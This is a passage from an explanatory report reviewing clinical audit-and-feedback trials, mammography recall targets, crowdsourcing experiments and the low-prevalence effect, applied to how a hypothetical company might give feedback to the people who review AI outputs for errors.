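Other trials have not clearly repeated the result. Gude and colleagues cite one in which identifying the top performers to a discussion group of physicians did not make feedback more effective. In *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features* (2023), McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues randomized 267 physicians in Ontario nursing homes to reports that compared their prescribing of high-risk drugs with either the median physician's or that of the quarter who prescribed least. Prescribing did not differ significantly between the groups, but only 27% to 31% of physicians downloaded the report. If the stricter comparison had cut prescribing by 10% among physicians who saw it, the average cut across all physicians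 assigned to it would have been only about 3%, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect.

The organization that sent the Ontario reports had rejected a top-10% benchmark because it might have led physicians to stop drugs that patients needed. The physicians who prescribe least are not necessarily the best. A company has the same problem if it treats the reviewers with the fewest false alarms as examples to follow, because some of them may approve almost everything.

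### Antibiotic letters and emails

A comparison with ordinary peers can work if it goes only to people who are doing worse than most, so that every recipient has room to improve. Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, selected 1,581 general practices in England whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top 20% for their area, leaving out extreme outliers. They randomly chose 791 of these practices and, in September 2014, sent every doctor in them a letter from England's Chief Medical Officer. The other 790 practices got nothing. According to the Department of Health's *Innovative trial to tackle unnecessary antibiotic prescribing* (2016), the letter told doctors that 80% of practices in their area prescribed fewer antibiotics per head.

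Over the next six months, the practices that got the letter dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 people, compared with 131.3 in the others, a reduction of 3.3% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 4.3%). Hallsworth and colleagues estimate that the letters prevented about 73,000 prescriptions. Printing and posting them cost £4,335, or about six pence per prescription prevented. The effect did not appear to fade during the six months. In a second part of the trial, posters and leaflets for patients did not reduce prescribing.

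The comparison may not account for all of the letter's effect. The letter also came from a prominent official and listed three things a doctor could do: advise patients on self-care, offer a delayed prescription, and discuss the problem with colleagues. Every recipient got all of these elements together, so Hallsworth and colleagues could not separate their effects.

A trial with 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles tested three measures aimed at reducing antibiotic prescribing for illnesses that do not call for antibiotics, such as colds and acute bronchitis. All the clinicians learned about the prescribing guidelines, and each practice also received none, some or all of the measures for 18 months. With "suggested alternatives", the electronic record offered other treatments. With "accountable justification", clinicians had to write their reason for prescribing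 an antibiotic in the patient's record. With peer comparison, they got monthly emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the clinicians with the lowest rates.

The table gives the share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic. The extra reduction is how much more this share fell than in the control practices, adjusted for the other measures a practice received.

| | At the start | After 18 months | Extra reduction in points (95% confidence interval) | A year after the measures ended |
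|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) | 6.3% |

Peer comparison and written justification both worked while they were in place. A year after they ended, only peer comparison still had a significant advantage over the control practices, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the justification prompts disappeared from the record, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

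A comparison with the lowest prescribers was safe here because none of the counted visits required an antibiotic, so the ideal rate was close to zero. The Ontario and English letters, however, also covered prescriptions that patients needed.

Clinicians prescribed less when each prescription required a written explanation, just as the online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer figures when each rejection required a correction. A company that wants fewer missed errors could therefore put the extra work on approvals, for example by asking reviewers for a short reason when they approve a large refund.

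Peer comparison can also lower morale. *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being* describes a five-month experiment with 199 primary care physicians. Some saw only the share of recommended preventive care that their own patients had completed. Others also saw a list of the 25 doctors with the highest rates and their own rank. On a seven-point scale, job satisfaction averaged 5.0 among those who saw the ranking and 5.5 among those who did not, according to UCLA Health. A ranking places most people some way below the top, even if they all perform well. The company can report what its best four reviewers achieved without naming them or telling anyone their rank.

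### Making a target concrete

When a report contains only a benchmark and no explicit target, recipients have to decide for themselves whether they are doing well enough. According to goal-setting theory, which Gude and colleagues draw on, ambitious targets work better than easy ones as long as people believe they can reach them. The 2012 edition of the Cochrane review linked targets to larger effects, particularly when combined with an action plan.

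A fixed target is easy to understand but becomes useless once most people have reached it. A target based on the best performers rises as the group improves, but people may be unsure what to aim for. Those who fall just short may also find it unfair if the differences are trivial. People commit more readily to targets they set themselves, but they may choose a low one so that they already meet it. A manager should therefore show them the benchmark and their past results before they choose.

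"Be more careful" is a poor target because a reviewer can't tell when they have met it. "Open the source behind every figure" is better because it specifies what to do and when, and two people looking at the same work log would agree on whether the reviewer had done it. The company can also measure compliance after one month, without waiting for enough seeded errors to estimate a catch rate.

A reviewer can meet even a concrete target, such as opening the source, by closing it a second later without comparing the figures. The company therefore still has to check whether reviewers who meet the target catch more errors.

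### Recall targets in breast screening

Dutch breast screening has for years used numerical targets for people who look for rare faults. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 6.8 million mammograms that 12 groups of radiologists read from 2010 to 2019. About every three years, auditors compared each group with targets for the recall rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, and the share of recalled women who had cancer.

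The three measures are linked, because multiplying the recall rate by the share of recalled women with cancer gives the number of cancers found per woman screened. Since July 2016, the targets for a woman's first screening have been a recall rate below 5%, cancer in more than 14% of recalled women, and more than 7 cancers found per 1,000 women screened. A group exactly at the first two limits would find 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007, or 7 per 1,000. A group that recalled just under 5% of women but found cancer in only 10% of them would find about 5 per 1,000, so it would meet the recall target but miss the other two.

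Looking at all three together also shows that recalling more women does not always find more cancers. At first screenings in 2014, one group recalled 12.4% of women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, while another recalled 3.6% and found 8.6. The auditors did not treat a low recall rate as good in itself, and in 2017 they advised the second group to recall slightly more women in case it was missing cancers. Its recall rate rose, and its detection rate was higher in 2019.

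The recall target for first screenings may have been unrealistic. It was 2.5% to 3.5%, but the median group recalled 4.9% in 2010 and 6.1% in 2013, after the program had switched to digital images. No group met all three targets for first screenings in 2010. In July 2016 the program raised the limit to 5%, but the median was still 5.9% in 2019. Geertse and colleagues point out that the targets came mainly from a laboratory study of older, non-digital images.

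The auditors' advice was also vague. All 37 recommendations concerned the recall rate, and none explained how to change it. Of the 24 whose results Geertse and colleagues could follow, 17 preceded a change in the desired direction, but the group met the target after a year in only 11 of those cases. The study had no comparison group, so the advice may not have caused the changes. The audits also lacked complete data on cancers that appeared between screenings, so the study can't show whether radiologists who recalled fewer women missed more cancers.

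A small experiment suggests that they might. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019), five experienced radiologists read the same 200 cases three times, at least two months apart. Twenty of the cases had cancer. The radiologists could recall as many cases as they liked the first time, at most 30 (15%) the second time, and at most 20 (10%) the third.

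| Limit on recalls | Median catch rate | Median false-alarm rate | Cancers found, of 20 | False alarms, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% | 16 | 34 |
| 15% | 65% | 8% | 13 | 14 |
| 10% | 55% | 5% | 11 | 9 |

Under the strictest limit, the radiologists recalled about 25 fewer healthy women but missed five more cancers. A perfect reader could have avoided those misses by using the 20 recalls on the 20 cancers, but the radiologists could not tell the cases apart well enough to drop only the false alarms.

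The medians give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7 without a limit on recalls and 1.8 with either the 15% or the 10% limit. The criterion rose from about 0 without a limit to 0.5 with the 15% limit and 0.8 with the 10% limit. The radiologists demanded more evidence before recalling a woman, but became no better at recognizing cancer. The area under the ROC curve, one of the study's own measures, fell from 0.84 to 0.75. However, radiologists rated their confidence only for cases they recalled, so a limit on recalls could lower that figure even if their skill stayed the same.

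The study had only five radiologists, so the exact rates are uncertain. All of them went through the limits in the same order, so fatigue or boredom could have contributed to the decline. They also knew that no patient would be affected, and they recalled far more cases than they would have in a clinic. Still, all five found fewer cancers under the strictest limit than with no limit.

### A paired target for the 40 reviewers

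If the company set a target of 85% for the catch rate alone, its reviewers could reach it without becoming more skilled by flagging about 22% of sound replies instead of 10%. Each month they would catch 30 more errors but hold up about 1,180 more sound replies. A target for false alarms alone would put the reviewers in the position of the radiologists in the experiment. To cut false alarms to 5% of sound replies, they would have to let their catch rate fall to about 56%, and missed errors would rise from 60 a month to about 87.

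A target for agreement would be worse. Two reviewers who worked separately and made unrelated mistakes would agree on only about 82% of replies. They could meet a 95% target by copying each other's verdicts or by approving everything.

A paired target sets a minimum for the catch rate and a maximum for the false-alarm rate. The company could ask reviewers to catch at least 80% of serious errors, the rate its best four achieved, while flagging no more than 12% of sound replies.

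| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Missed errors a month | Sound replies held up | Meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 70% | 10% | 60 | 980 | False-alarm limit only |
| Same skill, more flags | 80% | 17% | 40 | 1,640 | Catch-rate minimum only |
| Better skill | 80% | 12% | 40 | 1,176 | Both |

Reviewers can't meet both limits just by flagging more or fewer replies. They would need a d′ of about 2.0, up from 1.8.

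The mammography experiment is evidence that limiting one rate can worsen the other, and the Dutch auditors show that a large program can judge several linked measures together. Neither study compared a paired target with a single one. The Alabama trial supports basing the 80% figure on the best performers, but only for care that physicians could choose to give. The two limits are illustrations, and it is an inference that people who check AI outputs would respond the same way.

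The company still has to decide how many delays it will accept to stop one error. In the table's second row, reviewers hold up about 33 more sound replies for each extra error they catch. The company may prefer the second row to its present results if an error could cost a customer thousands of dollars and a delay lasts ten minutes, but perhaps not if each flag takes an hour to resolve. If it does prefer the second row, it should raise the false-alarm limit openly.

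Individual scores are also too uncertain for a near miss to count as a failure. On a test with 60 seeded errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate is exactly 80% will score below 80% over 40% of the time. A reviewer who catches only 45% may consider 80% unattainable. The company could set that reviewer an interim target of 55%, keep the same false-alarm limit, and add a target they can meet from the first day, which is to open the source behind every figure.

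## Delivering the feedback: source, format and frequency

Once a company has its reviewers' scores and a target to compare them with, it has to decide who presents the results, in what form and how often. The 2014 analysis by Ivers and colleagues and an analysis in the current Cochrane review compared clinical trials that made these choices differently. The number of comparisons behind each 2014 estimate is in brackets.

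| Choice | Estimated gain in points, 2014 | Current Cochrane review |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Supervisor or respected colleague 25 (10), investigators 15 (52), employer or standards body 9 (3) | Larger effects with a local champion whom the recipient knew |
| Format | Written 21 (50), written and spoken 19 (27), spoken 13 (15) | Larger effects with interactive feedback than with written or didactic feedback alone |
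| Frequency | Up to weekly 28 (5), up to monthly 19 (10), less often 14 (26), once 7 (52) | Smaller effects with repeated feedback |

The 2014 estimates are for comparing options, not for forecasting. Neither analysis is a randomized comparison, because the researchers in each trial chose the source, format and frequency themselves, and their reasons for choosing may also have affected the results.

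### Who presents the results

The estimate for feedback from a supervisor or respected colleague hardly changed as trials accumulated, going from 24 points with the four comparisons published by 2002 to 25 with the ten published by 2010. This is somewhat reassuring, but the source was unclear in another 33 comparisons. Hospitals that can find a respected colleague to present the feedback may also have staff who already care about the problem.

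The 2014 category also combines supervisors, who can discipline the recipient, with colleagues, who usually can't. The Cochrane finding is about a local champion who has an existing relationship with the recipient, which is closer to a colleague than a supervisor.

Feedback from strangers can still work. In the Ontario trial, whose main results appear in *Mailed feedback to primary care physicians on antibiotic prescribing* (Schwartz, Shuldiner and colleagues, 2024), the letter reduced prescribing by 5%. Its three signatories were the province's chief medical officer and the heads of Ontario's family physicians' college and of Choosing Wisely Canada, a campaign against unnecessary care. Few recipients can have known them personally.

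At the hypothetical company, the closest equivalent to a local champion is an experienced reviewer who works on the same queue. A 15-minute conversation with each of the 40 reviewers every month would take that person ten hours. We can only infer from medicine whether these conversations would raise the catch rate more than an email would.

### Written, spoken or interactive

In their Cochrane review, Ivers and colleagues found no significant difference between written, spoken and combined feedback. This doesn't rule out a benefit from interactive feedback, because spoken feedback isn't always interactive. A manager might just read out scores at a meeting, for example. The chance to ask questions and dispute a result may matter more than hearing it aloud.

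Interactive software does not replace a conversation. *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* describes a program in seven walk-in clinics that showed clinicians how often they prescribed antibiotics for respiratory conditions that never require them. Antibiotic use across all visits fell by 8% and then rose by about 1% a month. Clinicians also recorded those conditions 24% less often, and some admitted changing the diagnosis codes they used. The study had no randomized comparison group, but these admissions suggest that a reviewer who can reclassify a serious error as a minor one could improve their score in the same way.

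Small changes to a written report may do little by themselves. Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues (2022), in *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*, tested six changes at once on people who receive reports from five British national audits. Each participant saw an excerpt from a realistic report with some of the changes switched on and others off:

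- a comparison with the top 25% instead of the average
- a graph beside the text
- specific recommendations for action
- links that expanded to show more detail
- a photograph of a fictional patient with a quotation
- less clutter

Participants then rated how strongly they intended to meet the audit's standard, on a scale from −3 to +3. None of the six changes had a detectable effect by itself. Ratings varied more with which audit people belonged to, and whether they had a clinical role, than with the changes to the report.

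Among clinicians in the diabetes audit, predicted intention was 2.40 (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 2.93) with the graph, recommendations, patient's story and less clutter. It was 1.22 (0.72 to 1.72) with the graph, expandable detail and less clutter. The second combination may have scored lower because the graph and the extra detail served the same purpose, so people who got both had more to read without learning much more. But these were the best and worst of many possible combinations, and the researchers tested so many interactions that some would appear by chance. They intended the experiment to find candidates for real trials.

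The experiment also measured intentions, and most participants already had strong ones, which left little room for improvement. Participants spent a median of 67 seconds on the report. The researchers discarded 603 of 1,241 entries because someone had repeatedly completed the experiment to collect £25 vouchers. None of the six changes involved a conversation, so the experiment doesn't test the Cochrane finding about interactive feedback.

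Reducing clutter made the report slightly easier to understand, by about 0.2 points on the same kind of scale. Since a reviewer may spend one minute on a report, this is a reason to put two rates and one missed error on the first page and leave the rest out.

### Why the two reviews disagree about frequency

In the 2014 analysis, feedback given up to once a week had an estimated effect almost four times that of a single report. But in the Cochrane review, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, contrary to the reviewers' expectations.

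The analyses made different comparisons and used different trials. Ivers and colleagues sorted feedback into four frequencies, whereas Cochrane compared feedback that was repeated with feedback that was not, which put weekly and annual reports in the same group. The 2014 analysis also had only five comparisons with weekly feedback, and its pattern had changed over time. In the trials published by 2002, feedback given repeatedly but less often than monthly had an estimated gain of 1 point, compared with 10 for a single report. In those published by 2010, the estimated gains were 14 points for the repeated feedback and 7 for the single report.

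Both results can arise even if repetition always helps. Suppose feedback delivered in person improves performance by 10 points when given once and 12 when repeated, while mailed feedback improves it by 2 points when given once and 4 when repeated. Repetition adds 2 points in each case. Now suppose a review contains ten trials of repeated feedback, eight of them in person, and ten trials of feedback given once, two of them in person. The average gains are 10.4 points for repeated feedback and 3.6 for feedback given once. If a later review has the opposite mix, with two of the repeated-feedback trials and eight of the others in person, the averages are 5.6 and 8.4, and repetition appears to do harm.

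These numbers are invented, but mixes do change as health systems start mailing reports to thousands of physicians at a time. Cochrane's adjustments for baseline performance and co-interventions would remove only some of the distortion. Alternatively, repetition may really weaken feedback because people stop reading.

Two randomized trials have tested repeated feedback more directly, though neither compared weekly feedback with a single report. In *An Audit and Feedback Intervention for Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing*, Elouafkaoui, Young and colleagues (2016) studied all 795 National Health Service dental practices in Scotland that prescribed antibiotics. Feedback reduced prescribing by 5.7% compared with usual practice, but dentists who got three reports did no better than those who got two, according to *A Systematic Review of Dental Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*.

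*Pragmatic randomised trial assessing the impact of peer comparison and therapeutic recommendations* (Carney, Maclure and colleagues) randomized 5,073 family physicians in British Columbia to three groups. The first group received a personal prescribing report and a sheet of advice on treating urinary infections. The second received the advice alone, then both the advice and the report six months later. The third received nothing until the later mailing. After that mailing, physicians in the second group, who had already seen the advice, were no more likely to choose the recommended drug than those in the third (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.25). The second group's first mailing contained no personal data, so this comparison tested repeated advice rather than repeated feedback.

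The British Columbia trial leaves it unclear how much a personal score adds. In the first six months, the report and the advice together raised the odds of choosing the recommended drug by 28%. Compared with the advice alone, adding the report increased use of the drug by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A company might likewise find that a clear page on its refund rules provides much of the benefit of a personal report.

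In these trials, the best argument for repeating feedback is that its effect can fade. In Ontario, physicians who got the letter prescribed about 6% less than those who did not in the first three months, but only 2% less in the last three months of the year. Further letters might have prevented this, but the trial did not test them. More reports do not guarantee further improvement, however. In *An Evaluation of the Impact of an OPEN Stewardship Generated Feedback Intervention*, veterinarians in Canada and Israel prescribed 12% fewer antibiotics after a first report and 15% fewer after a second, but 38% more after a third. Such a large increase may well have had other causes, such as a change in the cases the veterinarians saw.

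Frequent feedback can also be out of date. Swiss researchers mailed physicians a report every three months, but the yearly figures were about nine months old because of delays in processing insurance bills, according to *Antibiotic prescription monitoring and feedback in primary care in Switzerland*. A company that logs every verdict its checkers give on AI outputs can report much sooner.

The company may not have enough data to report every week, however. A reviewer who sees 12 seeded errors a month sees about three a week. If their true catch rate is 70%, they have a 34% chance of catching all three and a 22% chance of catching one or none. Their weekly score would often jump between 100% and 33% even if their skill stayed the same. The company could instead report weekly on how often reviewers open the source behind a figure, and leave the catch rate for the three-monthly report.

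### Reports that never reach the reader

More than a year after mailing the Ontario letters, Schwartz and colleagues telephoned a random sample of 135 physicians who should have received one. They reached 59, of whom 18 confirmed that they had received the letter and 41 said they had not received it or were unsure. Some had probably read the letter and forgotten it. But only about a third of physicians had opened the letter in an earlier Ontario trial. The researchers had sent the new letter twice to try to reach more people.

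If only a third of the physicians read the letter and the rest prescribed as before, the average reduction of 5% would mean that readers cut their prescribing by about 15%. Getting more physicians to read it could therefore do more good than improving the text, although those who ignored it might be harder to persuade.

The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical company. Suppose reading a report raises a reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 76%. If 13 of the 40 reviewers read it, the team's missed errors fall from 60 a month to about 56. If 36 read it, they fall to about 49. The company can come close to 49 by showing the report when reviewers log in and giving them paid time to read it.

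Feedback can fail to reach staff even when their organization takes part in an audit willingly. Willis, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to improve the impact of two national clinical audit programmes*, interviewed 19 researchers, clinicians, audit staff and patient representatives about two British audits. One covers diabetes care, mainly in general practice, and had begun to release its data quarterly instead of yearly. Interviewees approved of the change, but those in general practice were barely aware of the feedback, and more frequent releases could not help people who never opened the file. It was a dense spreadsheet in which each practice had to find its own line and work out how it compared with others.

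The other audit covers hospital treatment of serious injuries. Interviewees considered it trustworthy and liked its new interactive tool, but a trauma network manager had probably used the tool fewer than six times and kept returning to familiar methods. This manager thought the feedback was mainly for surgeons and other clinicians and passed information on to them, but it was unclear whether they acted on it. Neither audit told recipients exactly what to do.

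Only one interviewee had worked directly with the injury audit, and all the interviewees came from the researchers' own network, so the study can't show how common these failures are. But they are easy to look for, and a company that sends its report to team leaders should check how many reviewers have seen it.

### Readers who did not believe the data

*Process evaluation of two large randomized controlled trials* describes interviews with 45 Ontario physicians who had read their feedback. Of these, 33 had been sent the letter. The other 12 were in a related trial and had been emailed a link to a report on several topics.

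Physicians who prescribed relatively few antibiotics tended to accept the data and feel reassured. Many high prescribers argued that their practice was different. Those in walk-in clinics and emergency departments said their patients were sicker, did not know them, and were less likely to trust advice to wait. Others doubted the data because it covered only patients aged 65 and over. The data also included "wait-and-see" prescriptions, which patients sometimes filled but never used.

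The researchers had expected physicians to object that their patients were different, so for half of those who got the letter, they adjusted the figures for patients' age, illnesses and other characteristics, and said so on the first page. This did not reduce prescribing, which was about 1% higher with adjusted figures than with raw ones (95% confidence interval 0% to 3%). Some of the physicians interviewed had not noticed the adjustment, and others still said that the comparison did not apply to them. They wanted to be compared with physicians who did the same kind of work.

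A formula that corrects for difficulty may likewise be fair to reviewers who handle difficult replies but hard for them to check. They would more easily believe a comparison of reviewers' false-alarm rates on refund replies alone, as long as each reviewer had checked enough of them.

Physicians already knew that they should avoid unnecessary antibiotics, but they found it hard to refuse a patient when time was short. They responded differently to figures on how long they prescribed antibiotics for. Many had not known that shorter courses were often enough, and patients rarely objected to them. Several said that they had changed their practice at once. This account fits the trial's results, in which the letter reduced prolonged prescriptions by 15% and antibiotic prescriptions overall by 5%.

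The interviews can't explain why so many physicians never read the letter, since everyone interviewed had read it. But they suggest putting at least one fact in a report that the reader doesn't already know and can use the same day. A reviewer who hears that they missed an error because the refund limit had changed in March can apply the new limit to the next reply. (Advice on what to do, and help with doing it, also went with larger effects in the Cochrane review.)

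### Visible gold items

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment that tested much faster feedback with people who label data for AI. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, drew boxes around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs each contained between 1 and 14 faces. In the baseline condition, workers missed more faces when a photograph contained more of them.

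A visible gold item shows workers the correct answer after they finish it. Workers in this experiment saw how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes contained no face, how accurate each box was, and where the correct boxes were. The researchers compared this with several standard ways of improving labels. They scored each box from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one, and gave a missed face 0.

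| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no feedback | 73.7 |
| Several workers in turn add to the same photograph | 55.6 |
| Low basic pay plus a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 |
| Photographs split into smaller tasks (two versions) | 67.5 and 71.7 |
| Pay set by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Visible gold, one photograph in five | 75.5 |

Only visible gold beat the baseline, and by less than two points. Its timing made little difference to the average score, which was 75.5 when all the gold items came at the start and 75.7 when they were frequent at first and then fell to one in 20. But quality held steady only when the items continued. When they came only at the start, it declined as people kept working, as it did without feedback. Offering a bonus for good scores worked no better than warning workers that they could lose future tasks if they scored poorly.

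A final version raised the score to 79.3. It displayed each worker's running accuracy, paid bonuses at two levels, and gave an extra gold item to anyone who had just failed one. It also blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low average. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show which ones helped.

Some of the improvement may have come from weaker workers leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody improved. Many people in the visible gold conditions stopped after a few tasks, and Hettiachchi and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that quality checks drove some of them away. The baseline also came from only 24 workers, and each condition used a different group, so a two-point difference could partly reflect who happened to take part.

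Because workers saw the right answer immediately, the experiment is closer to training than to clinical audit. It also used photographs that always contained faces, while only 2% of the company's replies contain a serious error. When errors are that rare, feedback after each item may make people more reluctant to flag anything, a risk that *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* examines. The result therefore applies better to raters learning a labeling task than to reviewers or monitors.

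### Contractors with no known colleague or supervisor

Many people who label data or rate AI outputs work through an online platform or an outside firm. They may never meet the person who judges their work, so they may have no local champion to deliver the feedback. None of the clinical trials described here tested feedback to these workers, so what follows is an inference.

The company could try to build the missing relationship by assigning each contractor the same experienced reviewer for several months and having that person answer questions about the rules before presenting any scores. Contractors could also discuss difficult cases in small groups. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback from peers in organized groups helped online workers do better work.

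A contractor who doesn't know the sender has more reason to doubt the data, so the report should make the data easy to check. It could show the faulty reply, the contractor's verdict and the rule that the reply broke, with a button for disputing the answer. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers can point out mistakes in the answer key only when the gold items are revealed to them. But workers can learn to recognize revealed items and warn one another, so the company should not use those items to measure anyone's catch rate.

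Pay can also change how contractors understand feedback. If the score in their report also decides whether they get more work, they may see the report as a threat and spend their effort disputing it or spotting the test items. Offering a bonus may not reassure them. In the face-labeling experiment, low base pay with a bonus produced much worse work than the baseline, and the researchers suspected that workers did not want to rely on a payment that was not guaranteed.

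When contractors work for an outside firm, the company may send feedback reports to the firm's managers, who may pass on only a general instruction to be more careful. The firm may also set speed targets that conflict with the feedback. A contractor who spends two minutes on each reply checks 30 an hour. If the report asks them to open the source behind every figure, and that adds 30 seconds to each reply, they can check only 24. A contractor with an hourly quota of 30 can't follow this advice until the company and the firm agree to lower the quota.

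Finally, contractors can leave more easily than employees. Suppose 40 contractors catch 70% of errors on average, and ten of them, who average 50%, leave after their first report. The other 30 now average about 77%, although none has improved. Before crediting the feedback with the higher average, the company should compare each contractor's results with the same person's earlier results and count how many people have left.

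## Giving feedback when AI errors are rare

Feedback after every item could make reviewers worse at catching errors as rare as those at the hypothetical company. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture, such as a gun in an X-ray of a suitcase.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when half did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the same effect in expert mammographers under real clinical conditions. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same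 cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

Detection rates keep falling as targets get rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. By the same pattern, someone monitoring an AI agent would be much less likely to notice a fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions than a common one.

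When people expect to find nothing, they demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the effect as largely, but not entirely, a change in how much evidence people demand.

In July 2026, Caruso, Fox and colleagues published *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 effects from 29 publications. Each effect compared a condition where targets appeared in 1% to 30% of images (usually 2% to 5%) with one where they appeared in 40% to 60%. The table gives the results in standard deviations. The paper's figures have the opposite sign (for example, g = −1.80 for the criterion) because they are the common condition minus the rare one.

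| | Change when targets were rare (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Criterion | +1.80 (1.46 to 2.14) |
| Sensitivity | −0.13 (−0.37 to 0.11) |
| Extra rise in criterion with per-item feedback | +0.97 (0.08 to 1.86) |
| Extra rise in criterion with summary feedback | −0.14 (−0.55 to 0.27) |

On average, people could tell targets from harmless items about as well as before, but they needed much stronger evidence to report a target. The ability to tell the two apart may still fall in some tasks, and Chen and Howe interpret the data from Evans and colleagues' mammographers as a sign that it did.

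The average of 1.80 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts (p = 0.013), which can happen when journals leave out weak results, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a likelier explanation. They also could not get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified. But they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction, with a prediction interval of 0.10 to 3.50. There is much less doubt that the effect exists than about how large it is.

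### What per-item feedback adds

The evidence for the finding on per-item feedback is weaker than the evidence for the finding on rarity itself. Its confidence interval only just excludes zero, and it was one of two significant results among 24 regressions, when about one would be expected by chance. It also relies on comparisons between different studies. But it was the main hypothesis, and several experiments that varied feedback directly support it. Caruso and colleagues cite two, one on watching for road hazards and one on matching unfamiliar faces, in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. In a third, on identifying cancerous blood cells, feedback raised the criterion of experts as well as novices.

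The likely reason is that feedback on every item repeatedly shows people how rare targets are. If the company told its reviewers the right answer after each of the 10,000 replies, they would learn 8,820 times that they had been right to approve. They would also learn 980 times that they had flagged a sound reply and only 60 times that they had missed an error, so about 16 corrections would discourage flagging for every one that encouraged it.

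A monthly summary might avoid this, since it does not repeat the lesson after each decision. But the table's result for summary feedback comes from only six estimates in a single publication. Caruso's team also describes a simulated mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which summaries that exaggerated people's misses lowered the criterion enough to reverse the usual effect.

Withholding feedback is risky in some tasks too. When people sort items along a continuous scale without learning whether they are right, they can broaden a category as it becomes rare, rather than miss examples of it. For example, people who look for threatening faces may start to count milder expressions as threatening. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. It has mostly appeared in classification tasks, whereas in visual search, withholding feedback has usually just weakened or removed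 the low-prevalence effect. If an AI became more polite, a person rating its replies for rudeness might begin to mark merely curt replies as rude, and the improvement would not show in the scores. Occasional gold items with fixed answers would help keep the rater's standard steady.

### How accuracy can rise while more errors escape

Suppose the company introduces per-item feedback and its reviewers' criterion rises by 0.5, from 0.38 to 0.88, while their sensitivity stays at 1.81. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether a rise of 0.5 is realistic, because it measures shifts relative to how much people differ from one another. If the standard deviation of reviewers' criteria were about 0.5, the extra shift of 0.97 standard deviations would be a rise of about 0.5.

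The function Φ, which reverses z, turns a point on the standard bell curve back into a proportion:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(0.90 − 0.88) ≈ 51%

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−0.90 − 0.88) ≈ 3.7%

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 51% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 3.7% |
| Missed errors a month | 60 | 98 |
| Sound replies held up | 980 | 366 |
| Flags that point to a real error | 12.5% | 22% |
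| Overall accuracy | 89.6% | 95.4% |

Reviewers now miss 38 more serious errors a month, even though their accuracy has risen by almost six points and a larger share of their flags are correct. A manager who looked only at accuracy and the share of correct flags would conclude that the reviewers had improved.

Reviewers who aimed for the highest possible accuracy would miss many more serious errors. At this level of skill, accuracy is highest at a criterion of ln(0.98/0.02)/d′, or about 2.15. Reviewers using that criterion would be right about 98.1% of the time but catch only 11% of serious errors, missing about 179.

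With the change in the table, the company avoids 614 delays but misses 38 more errors, or about 16 delays avoided for each extra miss. The change is harmful if a missed error is worse than about 16 delays. The company could build this judgment into the score by counting one penalty point for each delay and 25 for each missed error. The monthly total would then rise from 2,480 to 2,816, and the report would correctly show that performance got worse.

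A sudden fall in a reviewer's false alarms is a useful early warning that they may be missing more errors. If a reviewer goes from wrongly flagging 25 of 245 sound replies to wrongly flagging 9, chance doesn't easily explain the change, and the company can see it within a month. The same reviewer would catch about six of their 12 or so seeded errors instead of eight, a drop too small for the company to learn much from. False alarms also fall when people become more skilled, so the company should check whether the whole team's catch rate on seeded errors has fallen too.

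### Bursts of frequent targets

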